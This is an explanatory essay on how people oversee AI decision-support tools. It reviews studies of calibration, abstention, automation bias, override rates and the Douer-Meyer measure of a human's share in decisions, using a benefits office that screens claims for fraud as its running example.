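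Operators often know neither the base rate nor the AI's error rates. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (data-generating process), Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) tested how people update their beliefs when they do not know how a recommendation was produced. Each of 377 participants looked at 160 photographs of faces and estimated the probability that each person was over 21. After each estimate, an AI assistant classified the person as more likely over or under 21, and participants could revise their answer. The AI was right 76.3% of the time. Participants were right 61.8% of the time before the advice and 66.2% after it, and they left 78.6% of their estimates unchanged.

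Participants moved most when the AI contradicted a belief they were nearly certain of. Those who had put the chance that someone was over 21 at 10% or less raised their estimate from 2.5% to 31.8% on average when the AI said "over 21". Those who had been just below 50% moved by only about eight points. The AI said "over 21" for about 83% of people over that age and 30% of those under it. If its information was independent of the participants', then under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, its advice should have moved a belief of 2.5% to about 7% and one of 45% to about 69%, so the less certain group should have moved more. The large moves may still have been sensible, because people who are right 62% of the time are seldom justified in being 97.5% sure, and participants may have realized this when the AI disagreed with them.

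About half of the participants received the AI's overall accuracy and its success rate for each age group, yet they updated their judgments in much the same way as the others. Publishing error rates alone may therefore do little to help operators, who still have to work out what those rates mean for the case in front of them.

### What a confidence figure has to mean

A confidence figure could save operators that work if it is calibrated, that is, if it matches how often the AI is right. When a calibrated AI gives claims a 70% chance of fraud, 70% of them are fraudulent. Operators can read a fraud score of 74 as a 74% chance of fraud only if someone has checked such scores against outcomes at a similar base rate. In the example above, the label "82% likely to be fraud" would be calibrated in the first office but far too high in the second. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on confidence in medical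 AI, notes that evaluations of clinical language models rarely report uncertainty, although regulators and professional bodies now expect it.

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) studied how people use the confidence an AI displays, using simulated assistants, one calibrated and one overconfident. Sixty laypeople, 30 with each assistant, each answered 30 science questions, and 20 doctors each diagnosed 30 patients with a calibrated assistant. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their own. Afterward, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The calibrated assistant was right 71% of the time and the overconfident one 64%. When the overconfident assistant displayed 90% confidence, its actual chance of being right averaged about 77%.

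With both assistants, people who trusted the AI more were more likely to switch to its answer on the next question. The experiment cannot isolate the harm done by overconfidence, because the overconfident assistant was also less accurate. Doctors saw a calibrated figure for every patient, but their general opinion of the AI still affected how they used it. They accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

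Srinivasan and Thomason then tried to counteract misplaced trust by showing participants reasons for the AI's answer when their trust was low and reasons against it when their trust was high. When a real language model answered the science questions, this reduced under-reliance at low trust from 65.1% to 44.4% and over-reliance at high trust from 56.4% to 42.4%. In a separate test, a forced ten-second pause also reduced over-reliance. However, participants learned the right answer after every question, whereas a caseworker may wait months to find out whether a referral was justified, or never find out.

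Even a calibrated figure can mislead someone who uses it sensibly. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) argues that the AI's confidence must also fit the operator's own. If both are at least as confident of fraud in one group of claims as in another, fraud should be at least as common in the first group. Suppose the AI's figure is calibrated, so that 70% of the claims it scores at 70% are fraudulent. Within this group, however, caseworkers are most suspicious of untidy files, which mostly belong to honest people. A caseworker who combines the AI's figure with their own suspicion will then refer the wrong claims.

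Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested this idea in a card game with 703 participants. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile was red or black. They then saw the AI's confidence and could change their guess. In the three main groups the AI was perfectly calibrated, but the researchers varied which cards players saw so that players' impressions fitted the AI's confidence better or worse. When players started with the worse guess, those in the better-fitting groups switched to the better one at least 15 percentage points more often. Adjusting the AI's confidence figures to suit players in the worst-fitting group helped by only about two points.

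To check this fit, an office would have to record how confident its caseworkers are. It should do so before they see the AI's figure, because *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence drifts towards the AI's.

### When the AI should abstain or defer

An AI could withhold its advice when it is very uncertain, because real operators give weak advice too much weight. An operator who weighed advice perfectly would be worse off without it, since even weak advice contains some information.

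*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested abstention, in which the AI withholds a prediction, with 259 clinicians. They read about real patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each of three possible causes. Nearly all the predictions that the AI should have withheld were wrong. In those cases, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI, 50% when they saw the prediction, and 55% when the AI instead displayed "the model defers to you".

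Abstention brought unnecessary treatments back to about their normal level, but clinicians failed to give 42% of the treatments that patients needed, compared with 31% when there was no AI. The clinicians had all confirmed beforehand that a deferral was not an opinion about the patient, but Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may still have taken it to mean that the condition was absent. A caseworker could make the same mistake with a claim marked "no score". The test was also favourable to abstention, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to make the AI withhold every wrong prediction, which no real system could do.

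Abstention also affects how people respond to the advice they receive. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 455 people made financial decisions with an AI that either always gave advice or withheld it on two tasks. The researchers then compared how often people accepted advice on two later tasks. Among participants who rated their own financial skills highly, acceptance was 38.2% if the AI had always advised and 53.3% if it had sometimes abstained. Among the others, acceptance was 73.4% if the AI had always advised and 68.1% if it had sometimes abstained, a difference that was not statistically significant in the main analysis.

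The AI in this experiment abstained at random, and its advice was equally good in both conditions. Abstaining therefore made it more persuasive to self-described experts without making it more reliable. That helped here because the advice was always sound, but occasional abstention might also make them more likely to follow a system that gives poor advice.

With deferral, the software also determines who makes the decision. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces "learning to defer" to work by Madras and colleagues in 2018 and by Mozannar and Sontag in 2020. A system that learns to defer takes account of the human expert's likely errors as well as its own. A simpler method sends a case to a person whenever the model's uncertainty passes a threshold. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) compares the two methods and stresses that deferral must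 also work on inputs unlike the training data. The system in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) can decide alone, pass the case to an expert with its advice, or pass it on without advice.

When such a system decides a case alone, it is no longer decision support. The rule that assigns cases to the AI or the operator is then an important decision in itself, and someone has to answer for it. Abstention leaves every decision with the operator, so it is easier to reconcile with meaningful human control. An office should still test abstention first by comparing how its own staff perform with the advice, without it, and with a notice that the AI has withheld it.

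### Uncertainty that no confidence figure expresses

A model can calculate its confidence only from the data it has. The fraud system may report 95% confidence about a claim because its data don't show that the employer entered one month's wages twice. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) reviewed 50 works and found that methods for measuring a model's own uncertainty were far more developed than those for other kinds, such as uncertainty about the operator's competence, ambiguous communication, and changes in the world since the model's training. Only ten of the works modelled uncertainty about the human.

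Operators can partly protect themselves by judging a case before they see the AI's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) used ten existing datasets, with over 41,000 human decisions, to compare ordinary AI advice with an arrangement in which a person and the AI judge each case separately. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. This arrangement was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than ordinary advice. When ordinary AI advice was correct but contradicted people's own judgement, they adopted it only 34% of the time, whereas the second person sided with a correct AI 71% of the time.

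The arrangement has two drawbacks. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. It also did worse than ordinary advice when the AI was wrong, because the second person rejected the AI's mistakes only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received the advice directly. The same cases were often difficult for both humans and AI, so a second opinion based on the same file did not always expose the error.

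Sometimes an operator needs a fact to settle a case but cannot get it in time, and should say so. The experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) suggest that AI advice makes people less willing to do this, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate. A caseworker whose screen offers only "pay" and "refer" cannot record that doubt. The office could add an option to hold the claim until the employer replies, and give the caseworker time to use it.

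## Do human reviewers catch the AI's mistakes in practice?

Reviewers catch some of the AI's mistakes, but they also reject sound advice and make errors they would have avoided without the AI. They often do worse than the AI alone, although an operator who weighed its advice perfectly would do at least as well. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with an AI performed worse, on average, than the better of the two would have done alone.

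### Automation bias and its suspected causes

Automation bias can lead a person to act on wrong advice, which psychologists call a commission error, or to overlook a problem because the machine gave no warning, which they call an omission error. For example, a caseworker might refer an honest claim because the AI flagged it, or pay a fraudulent claim because the AI did not flag it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues on commission errors. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most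 experienced graded 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead experts, but not how often this happens at work, because products in clinical use make far fewer errors and no patient's health was at stake.

Omission errors can be just as serious. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten British breast-screening readers examine 60 cases without AI and then again with it six weeks later. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the median share that readers found fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze on these images slightly less often. But on the 14 cancer-free cases that the AI wrongly marked as suspicious, readers correctly cleared 39% with the AI, up from 21% without it. Unlike a wrong mark, a missed cancer leaves nothing on the screen to prompt a second look.

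Anchoring is one likely cause of automation bias. People shift their estimates towards the first answer they see, whoever or whatever gave it. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert.

Workload and deadlines probably make this worse, because agreeing is usually quicker than disagreeing. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024) point out in *The Value of AI Advice* that experts spend considerable time reconciling their judgement with advice that contradicts it. A caseworker with four and a half minutes per claim can accept a flag with one click, but may need a 15-minute phone call to reject it responsibly. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more as the AI's output becomes harder to check. This evidence makes workload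 a plausible cause, but it does not measure what happens when an office shortens its deadlines.

Reviewers may also expect more blame for overriding the AI than for following it. Medicine@Brown (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in invented lawsuits against radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or a chest abnormality. Its lead author, Michael Bernstein, warned that missing something the AI had correctly found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports a follow-up study in which 75% of mock jurors blamed a radiologist who missed a bleed after looking once at a scan the AI had flagged, compared with 53% when the radiologist had looked twice. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026)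 also cites American evidence that lay jurors are more likely to hold doctors liable for rejecting an AI's recommendation.

This doesn't prove that doctors defer to AI because they fear juries, but a similar incentive exists in other jobs. If a caseworker pays a flagged claim that turns out to be fraudulent, the record shows that they ignored a warning, whereas if they refer an honest claim, they can point to the flag. Publishing the AI's error rates may reduce this pressure, since Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that jurors were more lenient when they knew those rates.

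### Telling good advice from bad

Less deference would not necessarily help, because people also reject advice that is right. Mishra and colleagues measured both mistakes, accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice, in an experiment whose hypotheses and analysis plan they had registered beforehand. They asked 240 people with experience of buying or assessing used cars whether the asking price in each of 16 listings was reasonable or too high. An AI gave a verdict on each listing and was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only this verdict. Others also saw an explanation, or the AI's separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical data, or both.

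The main measure was appropriate reliance, the share of trials on which people accepted right advice or rejected wrong advice. It was 61.8% for people who saw only the overall verdict and 66.9% for those who saw everything. Both groups would have scored 75% by always accepting the advice. The group that saw everything scored higher only because it agreed with the AI more often. It accepted 77.4% of right advice, compared with 67.8% in the other group, but rejected only 35.4% of wrong advice, compared with 43.8%.

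Across all groups, participants wrongly overrode the AI on 20.8% of trials and rightly did so on 9.7%, so overrides introduced errors more than twice as often as they corrected them. This is partly because the AI was usually right. Someone who randomly overrides an AI that is right three times as often as it is wrong will make three bad overrides for every good one. Participants did slightly better, rejecting 39% of wrong advice and 28% of right advice. But for their overrides to do more good than harm, they would have had to reject wrong advice at more than three times the rate of right advice. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the ratio would have to exceed 19. Improving an AI therefore makes it harder for human review to do more good than harm, at least when all errors are equally serious.

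The separate verdicts also gave people false reassurance. The researchers chose the listings so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its two verdicts agreed. Yet when participants could see that the verdicts agreed, they caught 25.0% of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5% when they could not. Seeing the verdicts disagree did not make them more careful. Both verdicts came from the same model, so they could easily share the same mistake.

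Advice can also change which errors people make without changing how many. In Benk and Miller (2026), *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, some with an AI that was right 70% of the time. Recommendations made people readier to say the theme was present, lowering their response criterion (a signal detection measure) by 0.19 to 0.34 standard deviations compared with no AI. Accuracy and sensitivity, the ability to tell present themes from absent ones, did not differ significantly. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge had no effect on their criterion. A version of the tool that helped people explore the evidence without recommending an answer did not shift the criterion significantly, but people took 48.5 seconds per decision with it, compared with 28.9 seconds with a plain recommendation.

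Benk and Miller call the shift in criterion a "hidden bias", which assumes that the original criterion was better. Without AI, their participants were very reluctant to say yes, so a lower criterion may have suited the task. Even so, a benefits office that has decided how bad a wrongful referral is would not want a new screen layout to change its caseworkers' standard of evidence unnoticed.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

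If reviewers are poor at telling good advice from bad, a law that requires human review may offer less protection than it appears to. Ben Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies require, and that the policies therefore make flawed tools look safe.

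Green presents evidence that human reviewers sometimes defer too readily to algorithms and sometimes override them in harmful ways. Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they really were. American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Green concludes that discretion can add inconsistency and bias instead of removing them.

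Green also argues that human oversight shifts blame from the people who chose the system to those who operate it. When Detroit police arrested a man on a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "a horrible investigation". Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks an agency that trusts an algorithm only with frequent overrides should improve it or stop using it.

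Green himself acknowledges an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. He also accepts that asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the advice can help, though he calls the possible improvement an open empirical question. His argument is strongest against tools that are too poor to use without supervision. It doesn't follow that human review adds nothing to a good tool, or that a caseworker who can phone an employer is no better able to catch mistakes than one who sees only a score.

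But even a careful reviewer cannot see some faults. Before anyone had evaluated it independently, hundreds of American hospitals used a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sánchez recounts that a study of 38,455 hospital stays then found that the model missed two-thirds of cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not measure these error rates. Only the hospital or the supplier could have done so, which supports Green's demand for oversight by institutions. His point about blame also holds even where reviewers do well, because managers are still responsible for choosing the software.

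### A trial in which the combination worked

The strongest evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from breast screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the software gave each examination a risk score and helped radiologists detect cancers. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

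Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group. In both groups, it correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. Sánchez reports that the radiologists had 44% less reading to do. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

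Unlike in the laboratory experiments, the AI's output determined how many radiologists would read each examination, so the extra human attention went to the women at highest risk. The used-car buyers had only a verdict to accept or reject. Sánchez suggests that ease of checking matters too. A radiologist can inspect a marked region quickly, whereas checking a full diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. That could explain why 50 doctors in a 2024 trial scored 76% on complex written cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not test this explanation. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial that found a modest improvement with the same model.

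Unlike the laboratory studies, the Swedish trial counted the cancers found by the whole programme, not how often radiologists corrected the AI, so it could succeed even if radiologists showed automation bias. Suppose 100 women in a programme have cancer and the AI misses ten of them. If readers' detection of those ten fell from 71% to 39%, as in the eye-tracking study, they would find about three fewer. If the AI also helped them find ten more of the other 90, the programme would still find about seven more cancers overall.

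Pesapane writes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that American clinics widely adopted an older generation of computer-aided detection for breast screening, but studies of hundreds of thousands of women found no clear benefit. He blames both the way radiologists read alongside the software and the way hospitals evaluated and introduced it.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another good way to combine the readings, used in the ScreenTrustCAD study. Two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. Any examination that the AI scored above a set limit went to a joint discussion, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This did better than conventional reading, and the AI could not have influenced the initial readings. A benefits office could copy either design by giving high-scoring claims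 to two caseworkers or by hiding the score until a caseworker has read the file.

### Which remedies work

Having people judge a case before they see the AI's advice, a popular remedy, does not stop them from abandoning correct answers. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) asked 108 people 20 questions each about planning meals for someone with diabetes. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. They gave up 94 of their 203 correct answers (46%) when the AI was wrong and corrected 200 of their 481 wrong answers (42%) when it was right, so they were about as likely to abandon a right answer as to correct a wrong one. A first judgement is still worth recording, because it lets the office see when the advice changed someone's mind and whether the change was for the better.

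Results for forced reflection are mixed. Chen and colleagues gave each participant one of six aids. Displaying confidence levels improved accuracy significantly, but reflective questions written by the AI did not. With only 18 people per aid, the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect. A ten-second pause reduced over-reliance in Srinivasan and Thomason's simulations. In Mishra and colleagues' study, however, participants had to look at each listing for at least 20 seconds and still accepted most of the AI's errors. Extra time probably helps most when people can use it to get more information.

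Explanations often make advice more persuasive without making its errors easier to spot. In the used-car experiment, they raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but the share of wrong advice that people rejected hardly changed. In Benk and Miller's experiment, the recommendation with an explanation lowered the criterion most. Mishra and colleagues suggest that their explanations described how the AI had produced its advice but gave people no new evidence about the car. An explanation is more useful if the reader can check it. "Unusual income pattern" gives a caseworker little to check, but a link to two identical payroll entries would let them find the employer's mistake.

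General training about AI is not enough either. In a trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of ChatGPT's answers. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% consulted it and that those exposed to the errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

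A warning about the particular case may help more. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors trained in AI worked on six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each recommendation, a traffic-light colour based on the average accuracy rating from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. This is promising, but language models may detect errors planted by researchers more easily than mistakes they are prone to make themselves.

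Both trials used planted errors to measure reliance. An office could do the same in routine work by giving caseworkers old claims with known outcomes and deliberately wrong flags. This would show who catches the errors, but the trials do not show that regular test cases keep people alert. The office would also need more than 20 cases per caseworker, or would have to pool results across its staff, because someone who catches 12 of 20 planted errors could plausibly have a true catch rate from 39% to 78%. Planting too many errors, however, could teach caseworkers to distrust correct flags.

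### Loss of skill

Reviewers who work with AI every day may also lose some of the skill they need to check it. *Ontological deskilling* outlines the usual explanation: people practise less, leave more of the thinking to the machine and spend more time monitoring it.

Sánchez found only one study that directly tested whether doctors perform worse without AI after they start using it. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish endoscopy centres that had introduced an AI to point out adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Doctors there still performed some colonoscopies without the AI. In the three months before it was introduced, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 unassisted procedures. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of 648. The study had no control group, so a change in the patients could explain some of the fall. It also cannot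 show whether the doctors had lost skill or were paying less attention, or whether the decline lasted.

Patients might still benefit overall. In a separate randomised trial of 685 patients, this kind of AI raised the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. But declining skill weakens human control, because reviewers matter most when the AI is wrong or unavailable. The problem could be worse for new caseworkers who have never assessed a claim without a flag. Sánchez proposes testing unassisted performance at regular intervals, but acknowledges that nobody knows how often to do this. Assessing some claims each week with the flags hidden would give caseworkers practice and help the office notice a decline.

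### What an override rate can and cannot show

The override rate, the share of recommendations that people reject, is the easiest figure for an office to collect. Green notes that some official guidance treats very frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated. However, an office can't tell from the rate alone whether the human check works. If the AI flags 100 claims and is right about 80 of them, the override rate is 20% whether reviewers reject the 20 wrong flags or 20 of the correct ones.

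| Caseworker | Wrong flags rejected | Right flags rejected | Override rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every flag | 0 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 0% | 80 |
| Rejects flags at random | 4 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 20% | 68 |
| Rejects only the wrong flags | 20 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 20% | 100 |

The random caseworker looks as independent as the perfect one but makes more mistakes than someone who accepts every flag. A target rejection rate would not help, because a caseworker who has to reject a fifth of all flags can do so without reading a file. Sánchez points out that a rejection rate near zero may mean uncritical acceptance, but it may also mean that the AI is accurate, the cases are easy or the workflow leaves no room to disagree. A high rate may come from people who are tired of false alarms and reject flags by habit.

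To interpret the rate, an office has to investigate a random sample of the flags that caseworkers accepted and of those they rejected, to find out which were right. It can then compare how often caseworkers reject wrong flags with how often they reject right ones. If the two rates are the same, the caseworkers are doing no better than chance. Recording the reasons for disagreements also helps. Pesapane advises radiologists to write one line whenever they and the AI disagree, because after a year these notes will show where the tool fails in their department.

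Even a well-analysed override rate covers only the claims that the AI flagged. In the eye-tracking study, readers did much worse with AI than without it on cancers the AI had missed, where they had no recommendation to reject. In the benefits office, 80 of each day's 100 claims carry no flag. If a caseworker starts paying these almost without checking them, the override rate will stay the same, and the office will find out only by investigating some of the claims that nobody suspected.

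## How much of the decision remains the human's own?

An override rate covers only the 20 claims a day that the AI flags. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a measure that also covers the 80 it doesn't flag. It measures the person's share in the decisions, from 0% to 100%. The share shrinks as the person's decisions become easier to predict from the AI's output alone.

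Douer and Meyer distinguish role responsibility, the duty an organisation assigns to a person, from causal responsibility, the person's actual contribution to the outcome. A caseworker has role responsibility for every claim they sign. Douer and Meyer's model estimates the caseworker's causal responsibility, which may be much smaller.

### From uncertainty to a percentage

The model uses entropy, which in information theory measures how uncertain an outcome is. An outcome that is certain in advance has an entropy of 0, and the toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. If X is the caseworker's decision to refer a claim or pay it, its entropy is:

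H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the proportion of claims that receive each decision, and the sum covers both decisions. Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who already knows Y, the AI's output. In the benefits office, Y is whether the AI flagged the claim. The human share is the ratio of the two:

Resp = H(X|Y) / H(X)

If the caseworker refers flagged and unflagged claims at the same rate, the flag doesn't help predict the decision, and the share is 100%. If the caseworker refers exactly the 20 flagged claims, the flag removes all uncertainty about the decision, and the share is 0%.

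Suppose a caseworker refers 19 of the 20 flagged claims and 4 of the 80 unflagged ones, which makes 23 out of 100. Someone who knew only that total would be fairly uncertain whether any particular claim was referred, and this uncertainty, H(X), is about 0.778 bits. Someone who could also see the flags would predict much better, because the caseworker refers 95% of flagged claims and only 5% of unflagged ones. The entropy within each group is about 0.286 bits, so their weighted average, H(X|Y), is also about 0.286. Dividing 0.286 by 0.778 gives a share of about 37%.

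The 37% is the share of the uncertainty about the caseworker's decisions that remains after one has seen the flags. It is not the share of decisions the caseworker made, and they departed from the AI's advice on only five claims in 100. A single decision can also change the figure noticeably. If the caseworker had rejected two flags instead of one, it would have been 42%, so an office needs far more than one day's claims to estimate it.

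The share is easy to calculate from office records, because H(X|Y) = H(X,Y) − H(Y). Here H(X,Y), the joint entropy of the four combinations of flag and decision, is about 1.008 bits, and H(Y), the entropy of the flags, is about 0.722 bits. In their later paper on a laboratory test of the model, Douer and Meyer mistakenly printed H(X) instead of H(Y), which would give 30% for this caseworker instead of 37%.

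The full model compares the person's decision with everything the AI supplied, including the data it collected and its analysis. An office that compares decisions only with the AI's flags may therefore overstate the human share. A caseworker who refers claims that score above 80 and pays all the others would reject many flags, but anyone who saw the scores could predict every decision.

### Better AI, smaller share

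Douer and Meyer combined the formula with signal detection theory to predict the share before anyone uses a system. Their example was a weapon that classifies possible targets while a person decides whether to attack. They assumed the person knows the AI's error rates, has separate evidence and weighs both perfectly.

The human share of the decision falls as the AI's sensitivity rises and grows as the person's does. In one example, it drops below 20% once the AI's sensitivity is more than twice the person's, and is close to zero once the AI's is more than three times as high. When the two are equally good, the human share is 40% to 60% if both are accurate, but 60% to 80% if both are poor, because a poor AI gives people little reason to change their minds. A large human share may therefore mean only that the AI is not very useful.

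Douer and Meyer tested these predictions on the 60 students who sorted rectangles with help from a red or green light. For half of the students, the lengths of the long and short rectangles overlapped heavily, which gave them a sensitivity of 1. The other half had an easier task and a sensitivity of 2.3. Each student sorted 100 rectangles with a weak classifier and 100 with a strong one, and the first 50 in each set were mainly for learning.

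| Person's sensitivity | AI's sensitivity | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% |

The predictions were close when the classifier was weak. The largest error was for weak judges with a strong classifier. Their predicted share was 12%, but their actual share was 46%. They overestimated their own ability and overrode a system better than they were. They would have done better to follow the light every time, which would have made their share zero.

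A second experiment, with 30 new students, repeated this finding. Weak judges with the same strong classifier had a 43% share of the decision. The students also used an equally sensitive classifier with a much laxer criterion. It caught 99.6% of defective items but flagged 65% of good ones, so only 51% of its red lights were right. The model predicted a human share of 73% with this classifier. The measured share was 85%, about double the share with the first classifier, because the advice no longer suited the task. However, the combined sensitivity of student and classifier fell from 2.0 to 1.0, which was no better than the students could have done alone.

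Across the two experiments, the average measured shares in the six conditions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's predictions. Douer and Meyer take this as evidence that the model describes real behaviour. The model does predict which conditions will produce larger shares, but its estimates of the shares themselves can still be far off despite the high correlation. The predictions ranged from 12% to 87%, while the measured shares ranged only from 43% to 85%. The model was least accurate when the AI was much better than the person and both used the same criterion. This combination is likely to become more common as AI improves.

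Douer and Meyer acknowledge that their participants were mostly engineering undergraduates who did a simple task and, unlike most caseworkers, learned at once whether they were right.

The students judged their own contribution fairly well. Those with larger measured shares generally gave themselves more credit, but their ratings depended more on how good they thought the classifier was than on what they actually contributed. Douer and Meyer suggest showing operators their measured share, along with their own accuracy and the system's, so that operators and their managers can better judge the operators' contribution.

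### A person in the loop with no share in the decision

Douer and Meyer conclude that simple demands to keep a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". Even when an organisation gives someone full authority over every decision, how much that person changes the outcomes also depends on what they know, how good the AI is and how often difficult cases arise. In Douer and Meyer's weapon example, the person's share in determining the outcome is the same whether they must approve each attack or can only stop it, at least if one ignores time, because they have the same information either way.

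Other definitions of being in the loop do not depend on how much a person changes. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines a human in the loop as someone whose contribution the process needs in order to produce a decision. A caseworker who refers exactly the flagged claims meets this definition 100 times a day but still has a share of 0%, because the share measures the caseworker's effect on what is decided. A rule that requires a signature guarantees only that no decision is made without one.

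Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, give the example of an Israeli cheese factory where an operator presses a button to flush a milk container with detergent when a sensor indicates that it is empty. Across 30 containers, a sensor gives a false alert about once a month, so 99.975% of alerts are right. The operators estimated that, by remembering when they had last filled a container, they could tell 90% of the time whether it was empty. But even when an operator believes that a container still holds milk, the alert is right 99.8% of the time.

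Flushing a container that still holds milk costs 5,040 shekels on average, but this happens so rarely that obeying an alert the operator doubts has an expected cost of about 11 shekels. Going to check the container has an expected cost of about 748 shekels, because it usually delays production unnecessarily. An operator who wants to minimise losses should therefore obey every alert, which makes the human share zero. Even so, most of the colleagues the researchers asked held the operator responsible for a spoiled tank.

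This result depends on treating the operator's memory as equally reliable in every case. A container holds about four hours of milk, so someone who filled it half an hour ago has much better evidence against the alert than the 90% average suggests, and probably should go and look. In one of the study's scenarios, the shift supervisor had filled the container half an hour earlier but was out of the room when the alert came. An average share of zero can hide a few cases where one person's knowledge would have changed the decision.

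Douer and Meyer expect that organisations will have to choose between letting advanced systems act alone and limiting their use. They fear that people kept in the loop as systems improve will be there only to satisfy regulations. But in their model, a person with independent information can keep a substantial share of the decision. In the first experiment, a rise in the person's sensitivity from 1 to 2.3 lifted the predicted share with the strong classifier from 12% to 47%. Phoning employers could similarly increase a caseworker's share, if the office allowed time for the calls.

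### What counts as a contribution

The share measures how far a person's decisions differ from what the AI's output would predict, not whether the differences are improvements. The table shows the formula's results for five caseworkers who each review 100 claims.

| Caseworker | Flagged claims referred | Unflagged claims referred | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refers every flagged claim unread | 20 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 0% |
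| Checks every claim and finds that the AI was right each time | 20 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 0% |
| Checks every claim and corrects five AI errors | 16 of 20 | 1 of 80 | 34% |
| Means to follow the AI but clicks the wrong button on 5% of claims | 19 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 37% |
| Refers a fifth of claims at random | 4 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 100% |

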